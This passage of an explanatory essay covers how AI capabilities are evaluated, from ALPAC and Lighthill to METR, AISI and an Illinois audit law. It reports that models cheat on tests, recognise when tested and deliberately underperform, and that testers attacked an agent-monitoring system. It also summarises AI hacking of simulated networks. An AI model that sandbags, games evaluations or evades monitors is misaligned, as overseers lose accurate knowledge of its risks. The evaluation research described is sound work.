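DARPA returned to self-driving vehicles in 2004 with a race across the Mojave Desert, which no vehicle finished. In 2005 five vehicles completed a 212-kilometre course, and the winner averaged about 31 km/h. That was about half the top speed Strategic Computing had planned for, but the course was more than four times as long as the planned one. However, the organisers had given the vehicles a route to follow. By 2025 Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week in American cities.

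These vehicles relied on satellite positioning, better laser sensors, detailed maps and programs that had learned from examples. The land vehicle of the 1980s had a laser scanner too, but very little of the rest. So Schwartz was probably right that important ideas were missing. But his claim is nearly impossible to refute, because whenever a machine succeeds, a defender can say that the missing ideas have since been found.

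### The self-fulfilling verdict

A negative review can help make its own prediction come true. If it stops the research, the ability does not appear, and nobody can tell whether the task was too hard or the money ran out. After a favourable review, the work continues, so everyone can see if it fails. Counting correct forecasts therefore makes negative reviewers look more accurate than they were, at least in countries that took their advice.

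One way to check the reports' predictions is to look at places where the research continued. Machine translation research went on in Canada, where the policy of using both English and French created more demand than translators could meet, and in France, West Germany and Japan. The continued work produced a French system for abstracts written in restricted language, a Hong Kong system for Chinese mathematics papers, and Canada's Météo system for weather forecasts.

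About twenty years of continued effort did not produce good uncorrected translations of general text. The group at Grenoble University abandoned the approach it had followed until 1971, and its influential second system never went into regular use. The European Communities spent much of the 1980s on Eurotra, a project to translate between all their official languages, and ended it with no working system in prospect. ALPAC's pessimism about general text was therefore not merely self-fulfilling. But the United States probably did lose a chance to build narrow, practical systems like Météo sooner.

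The comparison is imperfect because Hutchins writes that the report also had a great impact on research in Europe and the Soviet Union. Fewer people everywhere were working on the problem, and a larger effort might have found the statistical approach earlier. But IBM's researchers needed computers and machine-readable text that hardly anyone had in 1970.

Météo's success also influenced researchers in Japan, who had worked on translation since 1957, mostly without practical applications. According to Nagao (1989), news of the Canadian service in 1977, together with European plans for a large project, persuaded them that Japan needed practical projects and more involvement by companies. The Japan Electronic Industry Development Association set up a committee on machine translation, which later reviewed ALPAC's findings one by one.

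JEIDA's *A Japanese View of Machine Translation* (1989) concluded that ALPAC's report, if it was a forecast, was wrong about both the growth in demand and the progress of the technology. It accepted several of ALPAC's other points, including the need for basic research and the lack of a good way to measure quality.

JEIDA's strongest evidence was about cost. A Japanese translation company charged an average of ¥2,550 a page for English into Japanese, while a rough machine translation cost ¥180 and a corrected one ¥2,100. This was progress, because in ALPAC's day corrected machine output had cost more than outside translators. However, JEIDA warned that the machine prices came from experimental services.

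The evidence about demand was weaker. Only 121 of the 1,874 companies in JEIDA's survey replied. The committee estimated that Japan translated 18 to 23 billion pages a year. That would have cost at least ¥45 trillion at the committee's own average prices, but it put the whole market at ¥800 billion, so one of the figures must be badly wrong.

JEIDA represented an industry that was selling translation systems, so it had an obvious interest in a favourable answer, but it was fairly candid about the systems' faults. Companies had sold more than 4,000 systems, but JEIDA had heard that buyers returned many and left others idle. Users complained that salespeople had promised too much. In the committee's own tests, a commercial system translated some sentences well, got others wrong and sometimes produced only fragments. This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than JEIDA's. ALPAC's judgment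 that machine translation was not worth buying no longer applied to Japan, but its description of uncorrected output was still recognisable 23 years later.

American officials noticed Japan's progress. In December 1989 the National Research Council, ALPAC's parent body, held a meeting in Washington, recorded in its *Report of a Symposium on Japanese to English Machine Translation* (1990). A panel that compared the two countries for the US government found that Japan regarded machine translation as a strategic technology (JTEC, 1992).

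Lighthill's claims can be compared with what happened in the United States, where federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. No American laboratory had built a highly general learning system by 2000 either, so cuts in Britain cannot explain why that forecast came true. The comparison is less useful for robots. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* reports that Lighthill's survey led the US Defense Department to set up its own panel on AI, and that DARPA then moved money out of robotics. Slow progress in American robotics after 1973 may therefore be partly an effect of his survey, which makes it poor evidence that he was right.

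Speech recognition could easily have become another self-fulfilling failure. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences had advised against DARPA's 1971 programme, but Roberts went ahead. If he had followed the advice, there would have been no Harpy in 1976, and the Bakers would have had no programme to join at Carnegie Mellon. When DARPA withdrew, IBM kept working on speech recognition until the agency returned in 1984. Evidence against Lighthill's verdict on speech emerged because neither the Academy's committee nor DARPA could stop everyone else from working on it.

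## Whether outsiders or experts should judge a field

A funding body that wants to know whether a field is making progress can ask its researchers, who know the most but whose jobs and grants depend on the answer, or outsiders, who have less to lose. Honest researchers can partly correct for their own interest in the answer, but not for selection. People usually enter a field because they think it will work, and many leave when they stop believing it, as two of ALPAC's members had done. A poll of current researchers misses most of those who gave up, so it will be too optimistic even if everyone answers truthfully. Specialists are also poorly equipped to judge whether their field deserves money more than one they hardly know.

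The case against outsiders is that they can see what a field has delivered but often not what has recently changed in it. An early version of a good idea looks much like a bad idea, since both are slow and work only on small examples. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to know what people tried before and why it failed. Without that knowledge, a reviewer falls back on general impressions or the standards of a more familiar discipline. Lighthill knew about neural networks but thought of them as brain research. He also misunderstood why chess programs lost. Any chess programmer could have corrected him, but an outsider has no way of noticing such mistakes alone.

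Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different claims. Outsiders can judge well whether research is worthwhile. ALPAC, for example, could count idle translators without needing to know how a program analyses a sentence. Specialists are needed to judge claims about a method's limits, and they quickly saw that Lighthill had not shown why a program could never learn its own heuristics. A test of present performance probably needs both outsiders and specialists. The builders know how to get the best out of a system, but someone else should choose the test material.

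### Independence and competence

Calling reviewers "outside" can mean that they do not build the systems or that they owe nothing to whoever pays for the review. It can also suggest that they know little about the subject. A reviewer can have any combination of these traits.

| Review | Independent of the builders? | Independent of the body paying for the review? | Technically competent? |
|---|---|---|---|
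| ALPAC, 1966 | Mostly. Two members had left machine translation | Partly. The funding agencies asked for it, but the Academy ran it | Yes |
| British council's computing panel, 1972 | No. Its members were computer professionals | No. It was the council's own panel | Yes, in computing |
| Lighthill, 1973 | Yes | Only weakly. The council's chairman commissioned it and the council steered it | A leading mathematician, but new to AI |
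| Schwartz, 1987–89 | Partly. He had sought money for a parallel computer | No. He controlled the budget | Yes, in computing |

ALPAC did best overall, largely because it included people who had once done the research. Former researchers understand the work and no longer need its grants, although they may want to justify their decision to leave.

Foreign specialists can also be competent reviewers with less at stake. The experts Agar names from an early list for Lighthill's inquiry all worked in Britain, so many of them probably cared how the council spent its money. American researchers did not depend on British grants, though they had an interest in the field's reputation.

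### The fusion minority report

Lighthill had already helped to review nuclear fusion research at the UK Atomic Energy Authority's Culham Laboratory, for a working party the Authority set up in 1966. His papers include a minority report against the programme, which he wrote with Frank Jones, an electronics executive and former deputy director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment.

Lighthill's dislike of fusion research helps to show what lay behind his verdict on AI. The combinatorial explosion has no bearing on fusion, but his principle that the best research stays close to practical problems does, since nobody could say when fusion would produce cheap electricity. Unfamiliarity cannot explain both verdicts, because fusion was much closer than AI to his own subject, fluid dynamics. The hot gas in a fusion experiment behaves in many ways like a fluid. His verdict on fusion therefore supports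 Agar's view that the principle mattered more than the technical argument.

The support is limited, because people without Lighthill's principle could also find good reasons to cut fusion. Hansard (1967), the official record of Parliament, shows that the technology minister, Anthony Wedgwood Benn, announced in July 1967 that the £4 million a year for fusion would fall by nearly half over five years, saying that ordinary nuclear reactors, especially the fast breeder, promised cheap electricity much sooner. Lighthill's principle can explain at most why Lighthill and Jones disagreed with their colleagues. Jones's signature adds little, since Agar describes him as another champion of applied science. A better test would be a field that was far from any use but making rapid progress.

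Benn was right that fusion power was a long way off. UKAEA's *Culham Campus marks 60 years of breakthrough energy research* reports that the site has set world performance records and is now contributing to a prototype power plant. Benn was wrong about the alternative, fast reactors. Britain closed its last one in 1994 and never built a commercial one.

The working party's procedure was worse than Lighthill's in 1972. Airey Neave, the MP for many of Culham's staff, complained that its members had spent only one day at the laboratory and had not consulted the staff (Hansard, 1968). The government also refused to publish the working party's report. Benn argued that publishing a public corporation's internal inquiries afterwards would be open to serious objection (Hansard, 1967). His junior minister, Jeremy Bray, gave a better reason. He said that people write differently when they expect publication,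 so an authority has to decide beforehand whether to publish.

But in the same speech Bray used unpublished opinions to defend the cut. He told Neave that "a powerful body of opinion" had wanted to close the work down altogether, but would not say whose. Lighthill and Jones may have been among the people he meant. If so, their dissent influenced a public argument, and the scientists at Culham had no chance to answer it. Benn did include one useful safeguard by promising to re-examine the decision in five years, because circumstances could change quickly.

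### Outside evaluators of AI models

ALPAC and Lighthill reviewed researchers who had no control over the review, whereas developers of AI models have much more control over outside evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that these evaluations typically happen when a company agrees to them or commissions and pays for them. Brundage (2026) writes that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food.

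Three of the best-known evaluators are funded differently. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, is funded mainly by donations, including some from the Security Institute. It refuses money from AI companies but accepts a lot of free use of their models. Apollo Research asks the companies it works for to pay the market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result and bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

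Apollo's rules remove the crudest incentive, but a firm that depends on fees still wants the next contract. METR avoids that problem, but it needs companies to give it access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank about how this affected its work. The need for good working relationships influenced how hard METR resisted deletions, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

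METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on particular models. The three without any company involvement are all about DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. For models that companies keep on their own servers, a donor can pay for the evaluator's time but cannot buy access before release.

Evaluators also get little time. The blogger miclchen collected published figures for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with an AI model's help and spot-checked them. The table gives some of these figures.

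| Model | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Less than a week each |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |

The European Union's code of practice for AI developers considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most such evaluations, and all of these periods were shorter. Evaluators need less time than Lighthill, who had thirty-nine days to learn a whole field, because they arrive with a team and ready-made tests. But new models sometimes need new tests. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. That was more useful than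 a hurried report that found nothing, which readers might have taken as reassurance.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators usually get limited access to the model and little technical information, which makes them more likely to miss dangerous abilities. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had fairly good access, including a version without guardrails and the model's unedited reasoning, but the model cheated so often that METR could not get a reliable measurement. Although METR was an independent evaluator, it based its conclusion partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

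METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

The terms for the *Frontier Risk Report* were better. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and none of them had the right to approve the published text. The companies could still delete their own non-public information, or withdraw without anyone announcing it. This last right is a serious weakness, because a company that expected an embarrassing finding could have left without readers knowing it had taken part.

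In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. Anthropic then arranged for the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. *Key Institutional Considerations* reports that disputes about publishing findings already threaten the independence of this work.

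Inside access can help evaluators. METR's *Updates* describes how a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. But evaluators who work inside a company for months may come to depend on its goodwill even more than visitors do.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, so that evaluators would not depend on any one company's fee. The plan would start the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, so evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole. The plan also would not give them any right of access.

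### The Illinois audit

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the state's law, SB 315, generally follows those of California and New York but is unique in requiring such an audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets these conditions:

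- The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of such models.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but not according to the result.
- The auditor must see all the material it reasonably needs, without deletions. The developer may forbid copying or note-taking and insist that the auditor read everything on site.
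- The report must describe the auditor's methods, any conflicts of interest and any material departures from the law's requirements.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with appropriate deletions.

These terms are better than most voluntary ones because a developer cannot refuse the audit or quietly withdraw from it. But the developer still chooses the auditor and makes the deletions. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free use of a company's models would disqualify an evaluator such as METR.

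Auditors will check whether a developer has complied with the law, which includes following the safety framework it wrote itself. They will also assess its internal controls, but the law does not require them to test a model's abilities. A developer with weak tests could therefore pass the audit by carrying them out as promised.

### Ways to improve a review

Appointing several reviewers helps only if they can disagree in public. The fusion working party had a minority report, but nobody outside could read it. METR (2026) did much better when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests.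 Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR published its reviews of both the original argument and the expected new version. Readers could therefore see that the conclusion held even though much of Anthropic's argument for it had failed.

The Science Research Council gave Lighthill's critics ample space to reply. By the page numbers in Agar's notes, Lighthill's survey takes up 21 pages and the four comments take up 24. But the council published the survey and the replies together, after Michie had lost his robot project. The critics also could not change the question or the choice of reviewer, or undo the council's early influence on the survey. A right of reply would do more good if critics could comment on the reviewer's instructions before the work began.

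In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a test together and agree in advance what each result would mean. Lighthill and Sutherland could have chosen a larger imaginary world for Winograd's program and written down how much each expected it to slow down. People argued about whether Harpy had met its targets because nobody had settled the details first. But the method is slow, so it would be hard to fit into three working days, and both sides have to want an answer. It also works only for questions that a test can decide, so it could not have settled whether Britain should pay for basic research on intelligence.

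That is a good reason to judge ability separately from funding. Specialists could publish a report on what a system does and what limits the method before a different group considers costs and alternatives. Benn came close to this in 1967, when he praised the outstanding quality of Culham's work while cutting its budget. Anyone who disagreed with him could argue about energy policy without defending the laboratory's physics.

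Specialists' judgements can never be fully separated from the decisions that depend on them, because specialists usually know what will follow from their answer. A researcher who expects a pessimistic report to close a laboratory has a reason to write an optimistic one. Evaluators of AI models can have the opposite incentive. Finding a dangerous ability may delay a release, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back may prefer not to find one.

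## What a failed test shows, and for how long

Even an evaluator who badly wants to find a dangerous ability can miss it, because a system that can do a task may not do it every time. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 5 percent of its attempts. A tester who stops after 20 attempts has a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of seeing no break-in, while an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 99 percent chance of getting in at least once.

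When n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate may still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate q at which n straight failures would happen only one time in twenty. That means (1 − q)^n = 0.05, which gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95 percent upper bound. From about 20 attempts onwards it is close to 3/n.

| Attempts, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
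| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Evaluators often run only a few attempts, as in the top rows of this table. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test how well models can hack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, several older models got only five attempts each at the largest computing budget. A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time has a 0.17 probability of failing all five.

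How much a low success rate matters depends on the consequences of failure. A 5 percent success rate is useless for landing aircraft but enough for stealing passwords, unless the failed attempts alert someone.

### Attempts that are not independent

The bound assumes that the attempts are independent, like coin tosses, but repeated attempts by one model at one task usually aren't independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

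GPT-5's success rate across the whole group of tasks was around half. But a tester who picked one of these tasks at random and ran it 20 times would have about a one in three chance of seeing 20 failures, compared with about one in a million if every attempt independently had an even chance of success. One in three may be slightly too high, because METR normally runs each task only six times. Six straight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 39 percent, so GPT-5 might eventually have solved some of the tasks it failed every time.

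To find out about a general ability, a tester should therefore try 20 different tasks once rather than one task 20 times. But different tasks can still be too similar. METR's measurements use a suite of about 230 tasks from about 80 families (METR, 2026). If a model failed every task once, the upper bound on its success rate would be 1.3 percent if all the tasks were independent, but 3.7 percent if tasks in the same family always had the same result. Neither figure would apply to kinds of task that the suite leaves out. For example, a model that failed every software problem might still be able to talk an employee into revealing a password.

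### The sensitivity of a test

Extra attempts cannot fix a fault in the test itself. If the testers give a capable model the wrong tools, for example, it may fail every time. The *sensitivity* of a test is the probability that it detects a capability when the system has it. Call this s, and let p be the probability, before the test, that the ability is present. After a failure, Bayes' rule gives

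P(present) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

The formula assumes that a model without the ability always fails. If 300 of 1,000 models have the ability, then p = 0.3. A test with sensitivity s = 0.5 misses 150 of those 300, and the other 700 models also fail, so 18 percent of the 850 models that fail have the ability. If s = 0.9, the test misses only 30, and the figure falls to 4 percent. If nobody has measured s, the chance that a model that failed has the ability could be anywhere from near zero to almost 30 percent.

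The starting probability, p, also matters. If two rival companies' models already have an ability, p for the next leading model might be 0.8. If that model then failed a test with 90 percent sensitivity, there would still be a 29 percent chance that it had the ability.

The number of attempts limits a test's sensitivity. If a model succeeds 5 percent of the time, even a faultless test of 20 attempts has a sensitivity of only 0.64. With p = 0.3, there is still a 13 percent chance that a model that fails this test has the ability. With 100 attempts, that chance would be less than 1 percent.

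Medical laboratories measure a test's sensitivity on samples from patients with a confirmed diagnosis. Evaluators can similarly give a test to models that have already shown the ability elsewhere, or train a model to have the ability, and count how many pass. But if five capable models all pass, the sensitivity could still be as low as 55 percent, by the same arithmetic as in the table. Showing that it is above 90 percent takes 29 passes in a row, and there may not be 29 models with a new ability, or even one.

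Human experts can show that a task is possible by completing it. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. But their success does not measure how often a capable AI system would fail the test, since such a system may need different help than a person does.

### When a finding expires

A finding of absence can be correct and still go out of date. A model that failed may succeed later with better tools or a bigger budget, and a claim that no existing model can do something may last only until the next release. Suppose a measure of ability doubles every D months, and the dangerous level is r times the level that testers found. After t months the measure has grown by a factor of 2^(t/D), so it reaches the dangerous level when

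t = D × log2(r)

If the measure doubles every 4 months (D = 4) and has to grow eightfold (r = 8), it must double three times, so the finding lasts about 12 months. Doubling r adds 4 months, while doubling D doubles the period to about 24 months.

The best-known estimate of D comes from METR, which introduced the *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model usually finishes much faster.

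In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days overall and every 130.8 days since 2023. With r = 8, a finding would last about 13 months at the faster rate and 19 at the slower. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

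### Doubts about the time horizon

The growth rate seems more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human had completed. The doubling time changed by no more than 10 percent. But an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the dangerous level stays fixed, that would change the 13 months to anything between about 8 and 18.

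The newest models are also too good for the older tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, puts the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That interval covers 3.6 doublings, or more than 15 months of progress at METR's faster rate. A safety team that put the dangerous level at 100 hours could not have known from this measurement whether models would reach it in under three months or in about a year and a half. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used then.

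The formula also treats every doubling as equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while above 30 minutes the difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a good reason to distrust a rate calculated from early models, but it matters less for forecasts about today's models, whose horizons are well past 30 minutes.

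A bigger danger is that D itself changes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for cybersecurity tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete with 80 percent reliability. The expected life of a finding with r = 8 therefore fell from 24 months to 14. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

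METR also estimates that scores on Anthropic's AECI benchmark have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, although it is unsure why (EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026)). If growth in the time horizon sped up by the same factor, 13 months would become about 7.

Cotra's own forecast gives a small test of the formula. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. At 4.3 months per doubling, reaching 12 hours should have taken between five and six months. Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached it. The interval around the 12-hour estimate is wide, so some of this speed may be noise, but Cotra decided her forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year already looked much too low.

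### The UK cyber ranges in 2026

The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching any. The range had almost no chance of detecting skill with industrial equipment in a model that never got that far. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version completed Cooling Tower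 in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version might also have succeeded with more attempts, since even ten straight failures would be consistent with a success rate of 26 percent. A higher limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, might have helped too, because performance was still rising at AISI's limit of 100 million.

AISI also wrote in April that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, because its ranges had no active defenders. It then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In tests reported on 1 December, GPT-6 Astra took control of the range without human help in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its own (AISI (2026), *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI's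 chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer" (Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

The result has important limits, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists:

- A setup error in a router let the models forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.
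- The range had automated protection software, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack.
- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. It had also switched off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation.
- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services.

The models might therefore fail against a well-run company, where someone could notice them and shut them out. But AISI thought better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so an attacker could afford many failures if nobody was watching.

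The Astra models' success also makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failure more informative, because before any model had completed the range, AISI could not be certain that a model could.

The expiry formula is hard to apply here because a score of zero gives no starting level for calculating r. At AISI's rate of 4.7 months per doubling, the seven months from April to November would allow a little less than a threefold improvement. If Zero Energy is much more than three times as hard as The Last Ones, it was solved sooner than that rate predicts, but a pass-or-fail result does not measure how much harder it is.

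### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. In the paper that introduced it in January 2025, Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8 percent on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools. A conclusion in early 2025 that AI systems could not answer most such questions would have held for less than two years.

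A percentage cannot keep doubling, so the formula needs another measure. One option is the odds, or right answers divided by wrong ones. The odds rose from 0.087 to 2.88, a factor of 33, or about five doublings in 22 months. That makes D about 4.4 months, close to METR's 4.3.

The agreement is partly luck, because odds on an exam and the length of a software task are different quantities, and some of the gain came from the tools. But the calculation shows how misleading a low score can be. At this rate, a score of 8 percent would rise to 50 percent in 15 or 16 months.

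### Sudden jumps

Extrapolation works only if test scores rise fairly smoothly. On a task with many steps, steady improvement can look like a sudden jump. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, all of which must succeed, with the same chance of success at each. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the attack in about 3 percent of attempts, while one that gets each step right 98 percent of the time completes it in 52 percent. A tester who recorded only complete attacks would see the success rate jump from almost zero to about half. Recording the average number of steps completed, as AISI did on The Last Ones, gives earlier warning.

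This may explain part of the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two models on tasks involving real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on the tasks it rated easy and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones, and neither model solved any of its "Elite" tasks. These are big gains for one new model, but much less abrupt than a change from never succeeding to always succeeding.

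Even with better scoring, models can improve faster than forecast. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to forecast models' time horizon on tasks they must answer without first writing out their reasoning. The median forecast was that it could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is probably already between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly everything in the test, but even the lowest plausible value, 8 minutes, exceeds the forecast for 2028.

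Evaluators can therefore use the formula to tell when a finding is certainly too old, but not to guarantee that it is still valid. They should retest whenever a stronger model appears, even if the calculated period has a year left.

### Test scores and real work

Some critics think that such calculations make findings expire too early, because test scores rise faster than the ability to do real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on tasks their models did inside the companies. For the same models at 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

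A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If a dangerous activity resembles ordinary work at OpenAI and the gap stays constant, a finding that a model lacks the ability would stay true nearly 22 months longer than the benchmark suggests. If the gap keeps growing, the finding would stay true even longer.

METR's evidence partly supports this objection. Its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Newsroom America reports that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

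How far to apply the correction depends on the danger. Naam's figures require success four times out of five on whatever work employees handed over, some of which may have been impossible. An attacker can choose suitable targets and may need to succeed only once. Hacking also resembles METR's tasks more than most office work does, because an attacker can check at once whether a stolen password works, whereas a laboratory may need months to learn whether a new line of research was worthwhile. Naam's objection is therefore a better reason to keep relying on a finding that a model cannot direct research than on a finding that it cannot break into a network.

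## Why a test can miss an ability that is present

A test measures *performance*, the score a system gets under the conditions the testers chose, such as the prompt and the number of attempts. Let P(m, t, e) be model m's average score on task t under conditions e, and let E be the set of all conditions that someone could realistically provide. The model's capability at the task is its highest average score under any of them:

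C(m, t) = max P(m, t, e), over all e in E

The *elicitation gap* is C minus the average score under the testers' own conditions. The archive's transcription program got 80 percent of words right at first and about 97 percent once the testers gave it more help, so its first test had an elicitation gap of at least 17 points. The gap may have been larger, since nobody can try every condition in E.

An accurate score is only a lower limit on a model's capability, which may be far higher. Recent studies have shown that leading models can often tell when they are being tested, and that some sometimes deliberately score below their ability.

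### Prompts, scaffolds and extra training

Rewording a prompt can improve a model's results more than switching to a stronger model. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) asked two Google models to multiply long numbers. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they told Flash to treat each number as a polynomial, which labels every digit with its place, it did better than Pro had with the ordinary prompt. A tester who used only the ordinary prompt would have underestimated Flash's ability to multiply.

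A *scaffold* is the software around a model that lets it work in steps, run tools and read the results. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 percent of the programming problems in the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark with little elicitation (effort to draw out a model's abilities) and 62.2 percent with a lot. The weaker set-up therefore missed nearly half of the ability that the stronger one revealed. This is one model on one benchmark, so it shows that a gap can be this large but not that it usually is.

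Strong models can now write scaffolds for weaker ones. In the 72 runs of *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), which used puzzles about what people believe and intend, these scaffolds brought weaker models closer to the scores of much stronger ones, though they helped less when the model receiving them was already good at the task. When writing a scaffold took a skilled engineer, testers could assume that most users would make do with a plain prompt, but that assumption no longer looks safe.

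However, more elaborate software doesn't always help. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their own coding scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither beat METR's default scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, although one of those defaults only lets the model act, see the result and act again.

Testers can also *fine-tune* a model, or train it further on a fairly small set of examples. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways of improving a finished model, including fine-tuning, prompts and tools, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Most of these raised test scores at least as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. These figures describe models that are now very old.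 Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it, but an outside evaluator with limited access to a model often cannot.

### Computing budgets

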